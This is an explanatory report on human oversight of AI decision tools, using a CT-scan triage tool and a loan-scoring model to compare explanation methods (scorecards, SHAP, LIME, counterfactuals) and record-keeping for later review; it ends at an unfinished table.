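# Explanation and review as aids to human oversight of AI systems in use

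## What does a person need to know to oversee an AI system?

In human oversight of AI, people watch an AI system in use and step in to prevent or limit harm. Public bodies and companies use automated tools in decisions about welfare, housing, credit, immigration and jobs, and hospitals use them to read scans. These tools make mistakes, and a person who sees only a score or a flag often cannot tell whether it is wrong. Explanations and records could help. An explanation gives reasons for an output, for instance by marking the part of an image that influenced it most. A record preserves what the system and the people around it did, so that someone can review the decision later. How much either helps depends on what the overseer needs to find out.

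### Monitoring, intervening and reducing harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given somebody the job, so a passer-by who happens to notice an error is not an overseer. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Appointing a supervisor with a dashboard and an override button is therefore ineffective if harm remains as likely and as severe as before. It may even make things worse, since it can create an illusion of control and leave the supervisor to take the blame.

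One of Gaube and colleagues' worked examples is a tool that reads CT scans of the head for signs of bleeding and other acute damage. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of bleeding and moves worrying scans up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist decides what the report says and whom to alert. Gaube and colleagues constructed the case to try out a template for planning oversight, so it illustrates the template but does not test it in a working hospital.

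The company that built such a tool is its provider, and the hospital is its deployer. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, take both terms from the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service; a deployer uses the system under its own authority. This division complicates oversight because the hospital's staff see the errors but often depend on the company to repair the model.

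Oversight can reduce harm through handover, error detection and synergy, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If a scan never reaches the AI server, for example, the radiologist needs to know that the tool has dropped out so that she can read the scan unaided. Error detection means recognising a bad output and deciding whether to override it. If the tool highlights calcified tissue as blood, the radiologist has to notice the mistake. In synergy, person and machine together do better than either would alone. This requires what researchers call appropriate reliance, meaning that the overseer rejects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones.

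Of these standards, only synergy takes into account the harm that overseers themselves cause. A radiologist who overrules a correct flag adds an error that the tool did not make. To avoid this, she needs to know the tool's weaknesses and also have some idea of when its reading is likely to be better than her own.

### Three layers of overseers

The radiologist works in what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer, where overseers correct single outputs before they do damage. They place a systemic layer above it, where senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review many cases together, weekly or monthly and after incidents, to find faults that can't be seen in a single scan. One such fault is drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, scanners or clinical practice change. These overseers can restrict the tool to certain patients, suspend it or have the provider retrain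 the model. In the compliance layer, compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies check the tool's use against the law, contracts and the purposes for which regulators approved it. They can order retraining or withdraw the approval.

The layers depend on one another. A radiologist can override a false alarm but cannot fix the model that keeps producing it, so she has to report the pattern to a higher layer. The layers also describe roles rather than individuals, so one person can fill more than one, as the radiologist does when she both uses the tool and oversees it.

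Baum and Laux see a problem in that double role. They distinguish a "gate", a person whose contribution the process requires, from a "switch", a person who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. They argue that oversight in the legal sense is the switch's role. By this test, the radiologist is a gate for the report, which needs her signature, and a switch for the worklist, which the tool reorders whether or not she reacts. Gaube and colleagues would call her an overseer in both respects. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who helps to make a decision is not well placed to check it independently. Baum and Laux want designers to plan for this conflict. They add that an overseer needs the capacity, information and authority to intervene, as well as the right position in the process.

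### Knowledge is one condition among four

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an effective overseer must have. Their account has four conditions, and a person who lacks any one of them is not effective:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. With a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its advice and report faults to the provider.
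- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The overseer must understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Somebody who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles through long uneventful hours will lose concentration, however willing she is.
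- Fitting intentions are a real wish to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees an admissions system could use the override to push down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

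Explanations affect an overseer's epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, from training to time pressure, and match each to the conditions it affects. They group methods of explaining outputs, what-if analyses and log files under the understandability of the system, which they link to epistemic access alone. Causal power depends on having options to stop, override or undo what the system does, and on the training and expertise to use them. If the radiologist could not change a report that the tool had drafted, even a perfect explanation of why the draft was wrong would not make the patient safer. Nor would it help if she had only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a button that does nothing or a chance to raise objections that the organisation routinely ignores.

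Explanations provide only part of the epistemic access an overseer needs. A heat map over a scan can help explain one output, but it doesn't show her which interventions are open to her or what would follow from each. She needs to know this as much as she needs to know why the system flagged the scan. Gaube and colleagues similarly break down monitoring, which they treat as signal detection, the task of picking out meaningful cues from noise. They ask whether the relevant cues are available to the overseer, whether she notices them and whether she interprets them correctly. Explanations can supply cues and help her interpret them, but whether she notices them depends more on the screen layout, her training and how tired she is.

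Power and knowledge may also be less separate in practice than in theory. In a drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports do not show that the participants knew less or performed worse, but they do suggest that an organisation cannot make up for a lack of choice by providing more information. According to *Don't blame me*, decision support can increase understanding, but designers must still give the overseer a real chance to prevent the bad outcome.

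Self-control and fitting intentions depend largely on how an organisation sets up the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects self-control with stimulating work and autonomy, and suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, though no designer can rule out a person with bad ones. Sterz and colleagues also point to conflicts of duty. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings may find that the second task gets in the way of the first.

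Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which polices privacy in the EU's own institutions, ties the answer to risk, with formal and fail-safe oversight where people's rights and freedoms are in serious danger and lighter arrangements elsewhere. Neither answer gives deployers a threshold to test against. The four conditions are also a philosophical proposal, not an experimental finding. They reappear in Gaube and colleagues' framework, but this is weak support because Langer and Baum helped write both papers.

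### Explainability, interpretability and reviewability

The terms for what an overseer might know about an AI system are not used consistently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. It cites IBM's distinction, in which explainability gives reasons for an output and interpretability concerns the model's inner workings. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), nearly reverses this distinction. It uses explainability for the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, or "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability for the meaning of the output in its context, or "why".

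A note that tells the radiologist why the tool flagged a scan therefore counts as explainability in the first vocabulary and as interpretability in the second. Others use the terms differently. Sterz and colleagues, for example, use interpretability to mean presenting inputs and outputs in a form that people can understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that explainability has no agreed definition, and NIST is revising its framework, so the vocabulary may change again.

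The rest of this report follows the Bank for International Settlements paper in using "explainability" for the extent to which a person can be told why a system produced an output, and "interpretability" for the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings. An overseer can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A radiologist can learn which region of a scan prompted a flag without understanding the network that produced the flag, and an engineer who understands a model's components may still be unable to give the radiologist a useful reason.

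*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) introduces reviewability as a property of the whole decision process, not of the model. A process is reviewable when its records let someone assess afterwards both a single decision and the process as a whole, from the commissioning of the system to the consequences of its use. The paper models this on English administrative law, under which courts review public bodies' decisions. Judges ask whether the official reached the decision properly, for instance by considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. They do not generally ask whether the decision was right, and the law imposes no general duty to give reasons.

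A reviewer can ask much the same question about an automated decision without examining the model's internal workings. She can look at which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on, what data the model received for this person and how far an official relied on the output. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this kind of review finds problems that explanations miss, because decisions often go wrong outside the model. An organisation may use a sound model for an unsuitable purpose, or build a model on a bad assumption. An accurate explanation of the model's output could then fail to reveal the fault.

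### Which question each overseer asks

In the hospital, some layers of oversight mainly need explanations and others mainly need records. The table shows the CT case, with the people and evidence as Gaube and colleagues describe them.

| Layer | Overseers | Question | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | Is this output right for this patient? | An explanation, such as a heat map or outlined region, checked against the scan, earlier images and the patient's history |
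| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Does the tool keep going wrong, and in which cases? | Records of many cases: alert rates, radiologists' overrides, incident reports |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Does the hospital use the tool as approved, and are its failures within the permitted limits? | Records: certificates, audit trails, reports of adverse events |

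Even in the real-time layer, an explanation plays only a supporting role. It can direct the radiologist's eye to a region, but the evidence of a bleed is in the scan, and Gaube and colleagues list misleading heat maps among the ways oversight technology can itself fail. Explanations also help more with false alarms than with missed bleeds. A false alarm comes with a highlighted region that the radiologist can check and reject, but a missed bleed may have no highlight at all, which can wrongly reassure her, so she has to read the scan as though the tool were absent to catch it.

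Systemic overseers sometimes need explanations too. In another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, the systemic overseers of automated insulin pumps for people with diabetes look at the control algorithm's intermediate states to understand why it made particular dose adjustments. They can do this afterwards only if the system stored those states.

If a log records the tool's outputs but not the radiologist's responses, it cannot show the safety team which flags she rejected. Totals can also mislead, because the monthly alert rate can stay level while the tool begins to miss bleeds in one group of patients and raises more false alarms in another.

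## How are explanations of an AI system's output produced?

Suppose a lender's model estimates a 34% risk that an applicant will fail to repay. She earns £28,000 a year and owes £18,000. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 20% or higher, so it refuses her. A loan officer oversees the model and can overturn its decisions, but he has nothing to check if he sees only the 34% figure.

The lender can give the officer reasons in two ways. It can choose a model simple enough for him to read, so that the model is its own explanation, or it can choose a model too complex for anyone to read and add a post hoc explanation, calculated separately from the finished model.

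### Models that people can read

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. The lender's card might give one point for an income under £30,000, two for debts above £15,000 and two for a recent missed payment. The applicant has three points, which the conversion table translates to a 34% risk. The officer can see exactly which facts counted towards the score.

A small decision tree reaches the same result by checking first whether she owes more than £15,000 and then whether she earns less than £30,000. Both are true, so the tree places her in a branch with similar past borrowers, 34% of whom defaulted.

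A generalised additive model is more flexible. It has a separate curve for each feature, meaning each input such as income or debt, and it adds up the heights of the curves:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + \dots$$

A fixed formula then turns the score into a risk. Because the curves can bend, the model can represent a risk that rises steeply up to £15,000 of debt and then levels off. The officer can follow the whole calculation by reading the height of the income curve at £28,000 and of the debt curve at £18,000.

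In this basic form, an additive model cannot represent a debt that adds far more to the score for someone with a low income than for someone with a high one. Developers can add terms for pairs of features, but the model may then no longer be readable. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the surfaces such models learn are often too irregular for practitioners to check against their knowledge of the field. Koike restricted each pair term to a simple bell-like shape. On six benchmark datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pair terms. Readability therefore depends on a model's complexity as well as its type. For example, a decision tree with 200 conditions is no easier to follow than many black-box models.

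People have drawn up scorecards by hand since at least 1928, as Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An algorithm can now derive them, along with trees and lists of rules, by searching for the model that minimises

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

where size is the number of terms or rules and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search is computationally hard in general, but a program named CORELS found the best rule list for a Florida crime dataset in under a minute.

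A readable model lets the officer see how this applicant's details led to 34%. It also lets the lender's systemic overseers read the model's rules before it scores anyone and consider whether they would accept those rules for every applicant.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin wants organisations to use readable models for all high-stakes decisions, partly because post hoc explanations are unreliable. A post hoc explanation simplifies the original model, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, the lender could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for one in ten, and the officer has no way to know which ones.

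A simple model that reproduces an AI system's outputs may still rely on different factors from the system itself. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern.

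Rudin also argues that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy on structured data, which means tables of meaningful features such as a lender's records. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on the contest's data, and an additive model that she and colleagues entered won a prize.

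She also offers a reason to expect such results. A limited dataset often permits many different models with nearly equal accuracy, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. This is a conjecture about most datasets, so it does not guarantee that such a model exists for any particular one.

The usual argument for complex models is that they often predict better. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that the highest accuracy on large modern datasets often comes from models that even experts struggle to interpret. For tabular data, the strongest rival to interpretable models is usually a set of gradient-boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports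 that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, while additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its neural network, which is designed to be interpretable, beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested. The network matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three.

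Rudin distrusts comparisons of this kind because researchers choose which datasets to report and tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they hope to beat. Her warning applies equally to people who promote new readable models. Still, the evidence suggests that the accuracy gap between black boxes and readable models on tabular data is often small and varies between datasets, so a lender would do better to measure it than to assume it. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. Even a small gap can matter, since one percentage point of accuracy over 100,000 applications is 1,000 decisions.

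There are fewer options for data that isn't in tables. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, still prefer readable models where feasible. But they acknowledge that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable form, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose now that the lender uses boosted trees, which nobody can read. The officer might first ask which of the applicant's details raised her score, and by how much. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the score.

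The best-known way to calculate the numbers comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Players join one at a time, and the rule credits each with the resulting change in the payoff. A player's Shapley value is the average of these credits over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee applied the rule to predictions under the name SHAP, with the features as players and the model's output as the payoff.

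In the lender's case, the calculation needs four numbers:

| Details available | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income only | 16% |
| Debt only | 22% |
| Income and debt | 34% |

If income comes first, it raises the risk by 6 points, from 10% to 16%, and debt then adds 18. If debt comes first, it adds 12 points and income adds another 12. Income's average is (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points, and debt's is (18 + 12) / 2 = 15. These averages add up to the 24-point difference between the average applicant's 10% and this applicant's 34%.

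For any number of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all *M* features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the average prediction when only the features in *S* are available. The term in square brackets is the change in the average prediction when feature *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. With two features, each fraction is one half.

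The result does not show that income and debt interact, which the officer might want to know. On their own, income and debt add 6 and 12 points, or 18 in total. The other 6 points arise only when a low income is combined with a high debt. The Shapley rule gives each feature half of them, so a bar chart shows 9 points for income and 15 for debt.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each feature can be available or absent, so *M* features form 2 to the power *M* groups, and each group needs its own average prediction. Two features need the four numbers in the table, ten need 1,024, and thirty need more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of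 groups or uses the structure of particular models, such as trees.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A boosted-tree model cannot simply run without the applicant's income. To get the 22% for "debt only", the software has to fill in incomes from some source and average the predictions, and the choice of incomes affects the result.

One option, called the interventional approach, is to draw incomes from all the lender's customers, whatever they owe. This can produce combinations that hardly exist, such as a £12,000 income with a £900,000 mortgage, and the model's predictions for such people may mean little. The observational approach draws incomes only from customers whose debts resemble the applicant's. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can assign points to features the model never uses, such as a postcode that is correlated with income.

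*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how much the credit given to each feature can change. Suppose that the observational calculation accepts only exact matches, and that no other customer has exactly this applicant's income or exactly her debt. Each group then contains only the applicant herself. The average prediction is 34% with income alone and 34% with debt alone, so each feature receives 12 points, compared with 9 and 15 before for the same model and applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten available features, yet the observational method gave some credit to each of the other seven.

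The well-known mathematical justification for Shapley's rule is that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this uniqueness applies only once somebody has chosen the payoff. Different treatments of absent features define different payoffs, and each payoff has its own unique answer.

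Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right treatment depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both methods. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in the order of each ranking, and recalculated the predicted risk. Following the interventional ranking reduced the risk far more, because some of the features ranked highly by the observational method had no effect on the model.

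The interventional version is therefore better for an officer who wants to know what this model did. Chen and colleagues think the observational version can help detect bias, because credit for a feature left out of the model, such as race, can show that other inputs stand in for it. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses race directly. Both points are valid, and the auditor can avoid this mistake only if she knows which version produced the numbers.

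In practice there are more than two versions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, some of which replace absent values with a fixed reference. The number of points to share out depends on the reference, and rises from 24 to 28 if the lender compares the applicant with a typical accepted customer at 6%. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that none is free of assumptions. They want anyone who reports an attribution to report its assumptions as well.

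Heat maps, like the one on the head scan in the hospital example, are often attributions too, with pixels or patches of the image as the features. They show which parts of an image affected the output but not how. In an example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on one photograph of a dog.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

SHAP compares the applicant with an average or a reference. The officer may also want to know how the score would respond if her details were slightly different. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method for this called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. For the lender, it would run as follows:

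1. The software perturbs the application, creating perhaps 5,000 variants with somewhat different incomes, debts and other details.
2. It runs the lender's model on every variant and stores the predicted risks.
3. It weights each variant by its closeness to the real application. A common formula is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variant at distance *σ* has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.
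4. It fits a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear one limited to a few features.

The last step looks for the simple model *g* that comes closest to the lender's model *f* where the weights *π* are large:

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The officer might learn that, for applicants very similar to this one, the risk rises by 1.6 points with each extra £1,000 of debt and falls by 0.9 points with each extra £1,000 of income. For text, the perturbation deletes words, and for images it greys out patches.

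LIME's slopes measure something different from SHAP's 9 and 15 points. If the risk levelled off above £15,000 of debt, LIME could give debt a slope of zero, because owing £17,000 instead of £18,000 would not change the risk. SHAP could still attribute 15 points of the difference from the average applicant to debt. An officer who confuses the two measures will misread the case.

LIME and SHAP are nevertheless closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if the software switches whole features on and off and uses a particular set of weights, largest for very small and very large groups of features. They use this result to estimate SHAP values from a sample of groups. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgement, and its contributions need not add up to the prediction.

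A straight line can also fail to describe the model, even close to the applicant, if the model's output changes abruptly there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the variants and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that choosing the variants at random adds further uncertainty.

LIME can also help systemic overseers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that some of its decisions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem because the test messages had the same headers. Explanations of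 a few cases were enough to show that the classifier would fail on other data.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's details that would have reversed the refusal, which she can't learn from the 15 points or the slope of 1.6. For example, the lender could tell her, "If you had owed £11,000 instead of £18,000, your predicted risk would have been 19% and we would have made you an offer."

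Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat this as a search. The software starts from the real application *x* and looks for a changed version *x′* that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first part measures how far the model's output is from the target *y′*, here a risk just under 20%. The second measures how far the changed application is from the real one. The software raises λ step by step, giving the first part more weight, until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search runs on the lender's actual model, it does not depend on a straight-line approximation. LIME's slope of 1.6 points suggests that the applicant would have to owe almost £9,000 less, but the search finds that £7,000 less is enough.

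The definition of distance determines which change counts as smallest. Suppose that an income of £39,000 would also have brought the risk down to 19%. Measured in pounds, the £7,000 change in debt is smaller than the £11,000 change in income. Wachter and colleagues instead divide each change by the feature's typical spread among customers, measured as the median distance from the median. If that spread is £4,000 for debt and £10,000 for income, the debt change scores 1.75 and the income change 1.1, so the software selects the income change. But paying off £7,000 may be much easier for the applicant than finding a job that pays £11,000 more. Rudin objects that the most useful explanation gives the change that is easiest for the applicant to make, and that the lender rarely knows which change that is. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which only partly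 solves the problem.

A poor distance measure can also produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues tested the search on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the spread-adjusted distance, it kept the grade average the same and changed the exam score. For Black students it also changed race, which showed that the model's predictions for those students depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show whether the predictions depend on race, because it describes only one way the output could have been different.

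A counterfactual shows the officer what would have to be different for the decision to change, which helps him find wrong data. If the applicant replies that she owes only £10,000, he knows that the discrepancy is large enough to change the decision. Counterfactuals are less useful to a radiologist, because the smallest change that reverses an image model's output is often a scatter of pixel alterations too small to see. Wachter and colleagues say that the method needs further research before anyone can rely on it for image models.

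### Similar cases and displayed uncertainty

Doctors and lawyers often justify a judgement by pointing to earlier cases, and software can explain a model's output the same way. The lender's software might show that 17 of the 50 past borrowers most like the applicant defaulted, which is 34%. A nearest-neighbour model calculates its score from those 50 cases, so the explanation is faithful to how the score was produced. If a different model produced the score and the software looked up similar customers afterwards, the cases illustrate the score but don't show how it was calculated.

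Developers have extended the idea to more powerful models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) applies it to large pre-trained models for tables. For images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. The network adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the examples show the officer or doctor what it actually computed.

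Similar cases help an overseer consider whether a person is really like the people behind the prediction. The officer may notice that most of the 50 borrowers were self-employed, while the applicant is a nurse with a permanent contract. However, the lender knows the outcomes only for people it lent money to. If it has always refused applicants like her, there may be no close cases to show.

Showing the officer how uncertain a prediction is can help him decide which cases to examine more closely, though it doesn't explain the prediction. The 34% already expresses one kind of uncertainty, since about 34 of every 100 applicants with that score will default if the model is well calibrated. But the 34% may itself be unreliable. To show this, the lender could train several equally accurate models, which Rudin observes often disagree about individuals, and display the range of their predictions.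 If the range were 32% to 36%, the applicant would be refused whichever model the lender had picked. A range of 12% to 55% would mean that the decision depended on the choice of model, which would give the officer good reason to examine the case himself.

### When a faithful explanation accompanies a wrong decision

Suppose the SHAP calculation for the applicant is exact and debt did add 15 points to her score, but £12,000 of the £18,000 belongs to another customer with the same name. The attribution is still faithful, since it correctly describes what the model computed from the data it received, but the refusal is a mistake. The bar for debt looks the same as it would if she owed all the money. Such errors are common when models need many inputs. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers on a form with 130 questions, more than half of the forms will contain at least one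 error.

The data can also be correct while the model has learned a bad rule. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for building readable models, warns that the rules may reflect bias or faulty measurement and that users should not treat them as causal without checking them against expert knowledge. Scorecards have this weakness as much as black boxes do. Sarpong and Commey similarly point out that most attributions describe statistical association. "Debt contributes 15 points" does not mean that debt causes default. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual, too, describes only what the decision-maker believes. Their example is someone who trusts Capricorns more than other people. An accurate explanation of that person's judgement would mention the star sign, but the judgement would still be unfounded.

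Even an accurate 34% estimate of default risk does not establish whether the lender should have refused, since about 66 of every 100 such applicants would repay. The refusal also depends on the 20% limit, a lender policy that an attribution of the score does not show.

Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as necessary for most explanations but not sufficient. A faithful explanation exposes the newsgroup classifier's fault because anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. But a loan officer expects to see income and debt, so nothing in the bar chart would make him suspicious. To discover the other customer's loan, he would have to compare the £18,000 with the applicant's own statements.

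## What records make an AI-assisted decision reviewable?

A loan officer who compares the £18,000 with the applicant's own statements can catch the mistake before he refuses her. If he doesn't, someone else may have to find it later using the records the lender kept, perhaps after the lender has corrected its files and replaced the model. The reviewability framework of Cobbe and colleagues is a method for deciding in advance which records to keep.

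### What the framework takes from administrative law

English courts review how a public body made its decision, so a body that loses a judicial review may be free to make the same decision again by lawful means, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*. Cobbe and colleagues identify several rules that judges have developed for officials and that also bear on automated decisions. The legally named decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. She may not rely on factually wrong information, and she must avoid even the appearance of bias.

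A reviewer can use each rule to work out where in the process evidence should exist. To find out whether an official handed the decision to the model, she needs to know what he did after seeing its output, and to check whether he relied on false information, she needs the model's input data. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, had already begun to draw up such questions for public bodies that use machine learning.

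In their 2021 framework, Cobbe and colleagues extend the approach to companies. They carry over the practice of reviewing the whole process behind a decision, but they do not argue that a private lender should meet the legal standards for public bodies.

### Twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. The table's last column gives an example of a record the lender might keep at each step.

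| Stage | Step | Example of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement | The contract, including the lender's right to audit its supplier |
| | Problem definition | Board minutes on why the lender wants a model and which decisions it will affect |
| | Impact assessment | The risks that assessors found and what the lender did about them |
| Model building | Data collection | Where the data on past loans came from and whom they leave out |
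| | Pre-processing | How developers filled in missing incomes |
| | Training | The settings, and the methods that developers tried and dropped |
| | Testing | Error rates, and the definition of fairness that developers chose |
| Decision-making | Deployment | Staff training and operating instructions |
| | Use | The applicant's data, the score and the officer's response |
| | Consequences | The refusal letter, and later checks for patterns in refusals |
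| Investigation | Audit | Who examined the process, why, and what they found |
| | Disclosure | Which records the lender released, to whom and when |

Earlier accounts of the machine learning process mostly began with data and ended with deployment, so they left out commissioning and investigation. Decisions made during commissioning can determine whether a review is possible. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company and contained its intellectual property. A contractual right to audit the supplier could have prevented this.

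Reformers ask for impact assessments more often than any other record from the commissioning stage. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* gives public authorities a ready-made assessment tool, which the organisation revised in December 2025. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) want the UK to require an assessment of automated systems for government, either while a system is being designed or before it is bought.

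Testing records matter because the choices developers make in testing are often value judgements. Cobbe and colleagues recall a dispute over a US tool that predicts reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Each side used a reasonable definition of fairness, but in practice no tool could satisfy both. A reviewer therefore needs to know which definition the developers chose and why.

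For the use step, the lender has to record what people did, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. A rule requiring officers to verify large debts is not evidence that this officer verified this debt.

### Four tests of a record

Keeping more records does not necessarily make a decision easier to review. Cobbe and colleagues propose four tests of whether a record is useful:

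- It is relevant if it suits the person who will hold the organisation to account. A complaints handler needs one applicant's data, while a regulator may want refusal rates for thousands of applicants.
- It is accurate if it is correct, complete and representative.
- It is proportionate if its level of detail matches what the reviewer needs to find out. Nobody needs a log of the officer's every keystroke to check a debt.
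- It is comprehensible if the reviewer can understand it. A refusal marked "RC-14" fails this test unless she also has the list of codes.

Records that pass these tests work best against what Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity, where nobody thought to write something down. They seem less effective against intentional opacity, where a company conceals its system for commercial reasons, though Cobbe and colleagues expect records to do much to overcome that too. A company with excellent records can still refuse to show them, so records overcome concealment only when the reviewer has the power to obtain them. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports, for example, that Goldman Sachs asked New York State to continue withholding investigative records from the public after an open-records request.

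Some models are too complex for even an expert to follow, including with a full log of their inputs and outputs. Plainer records can help if the only difficulty is that the reviewer lacks technical training. Records can also make a process more opaque when an organisation hands over a mass of disordered material, either on purpose or because it never considered who would have to read it.

### A refused applicant complains a year later

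Suppose the applicant discovers a year after her refusal that the lender had counted the other customer's £12,000 as her debt, and she complains. By then the credit bureau has corrected its file, so the lender's system shows a debt of £6,000. The lender has also replaced its model and now refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 12% or more, instead of 20%. The table lists each record a complaints handler needs to work out what happened, and what she cannot establish without it.

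| Record from the day of the refusal | What she cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
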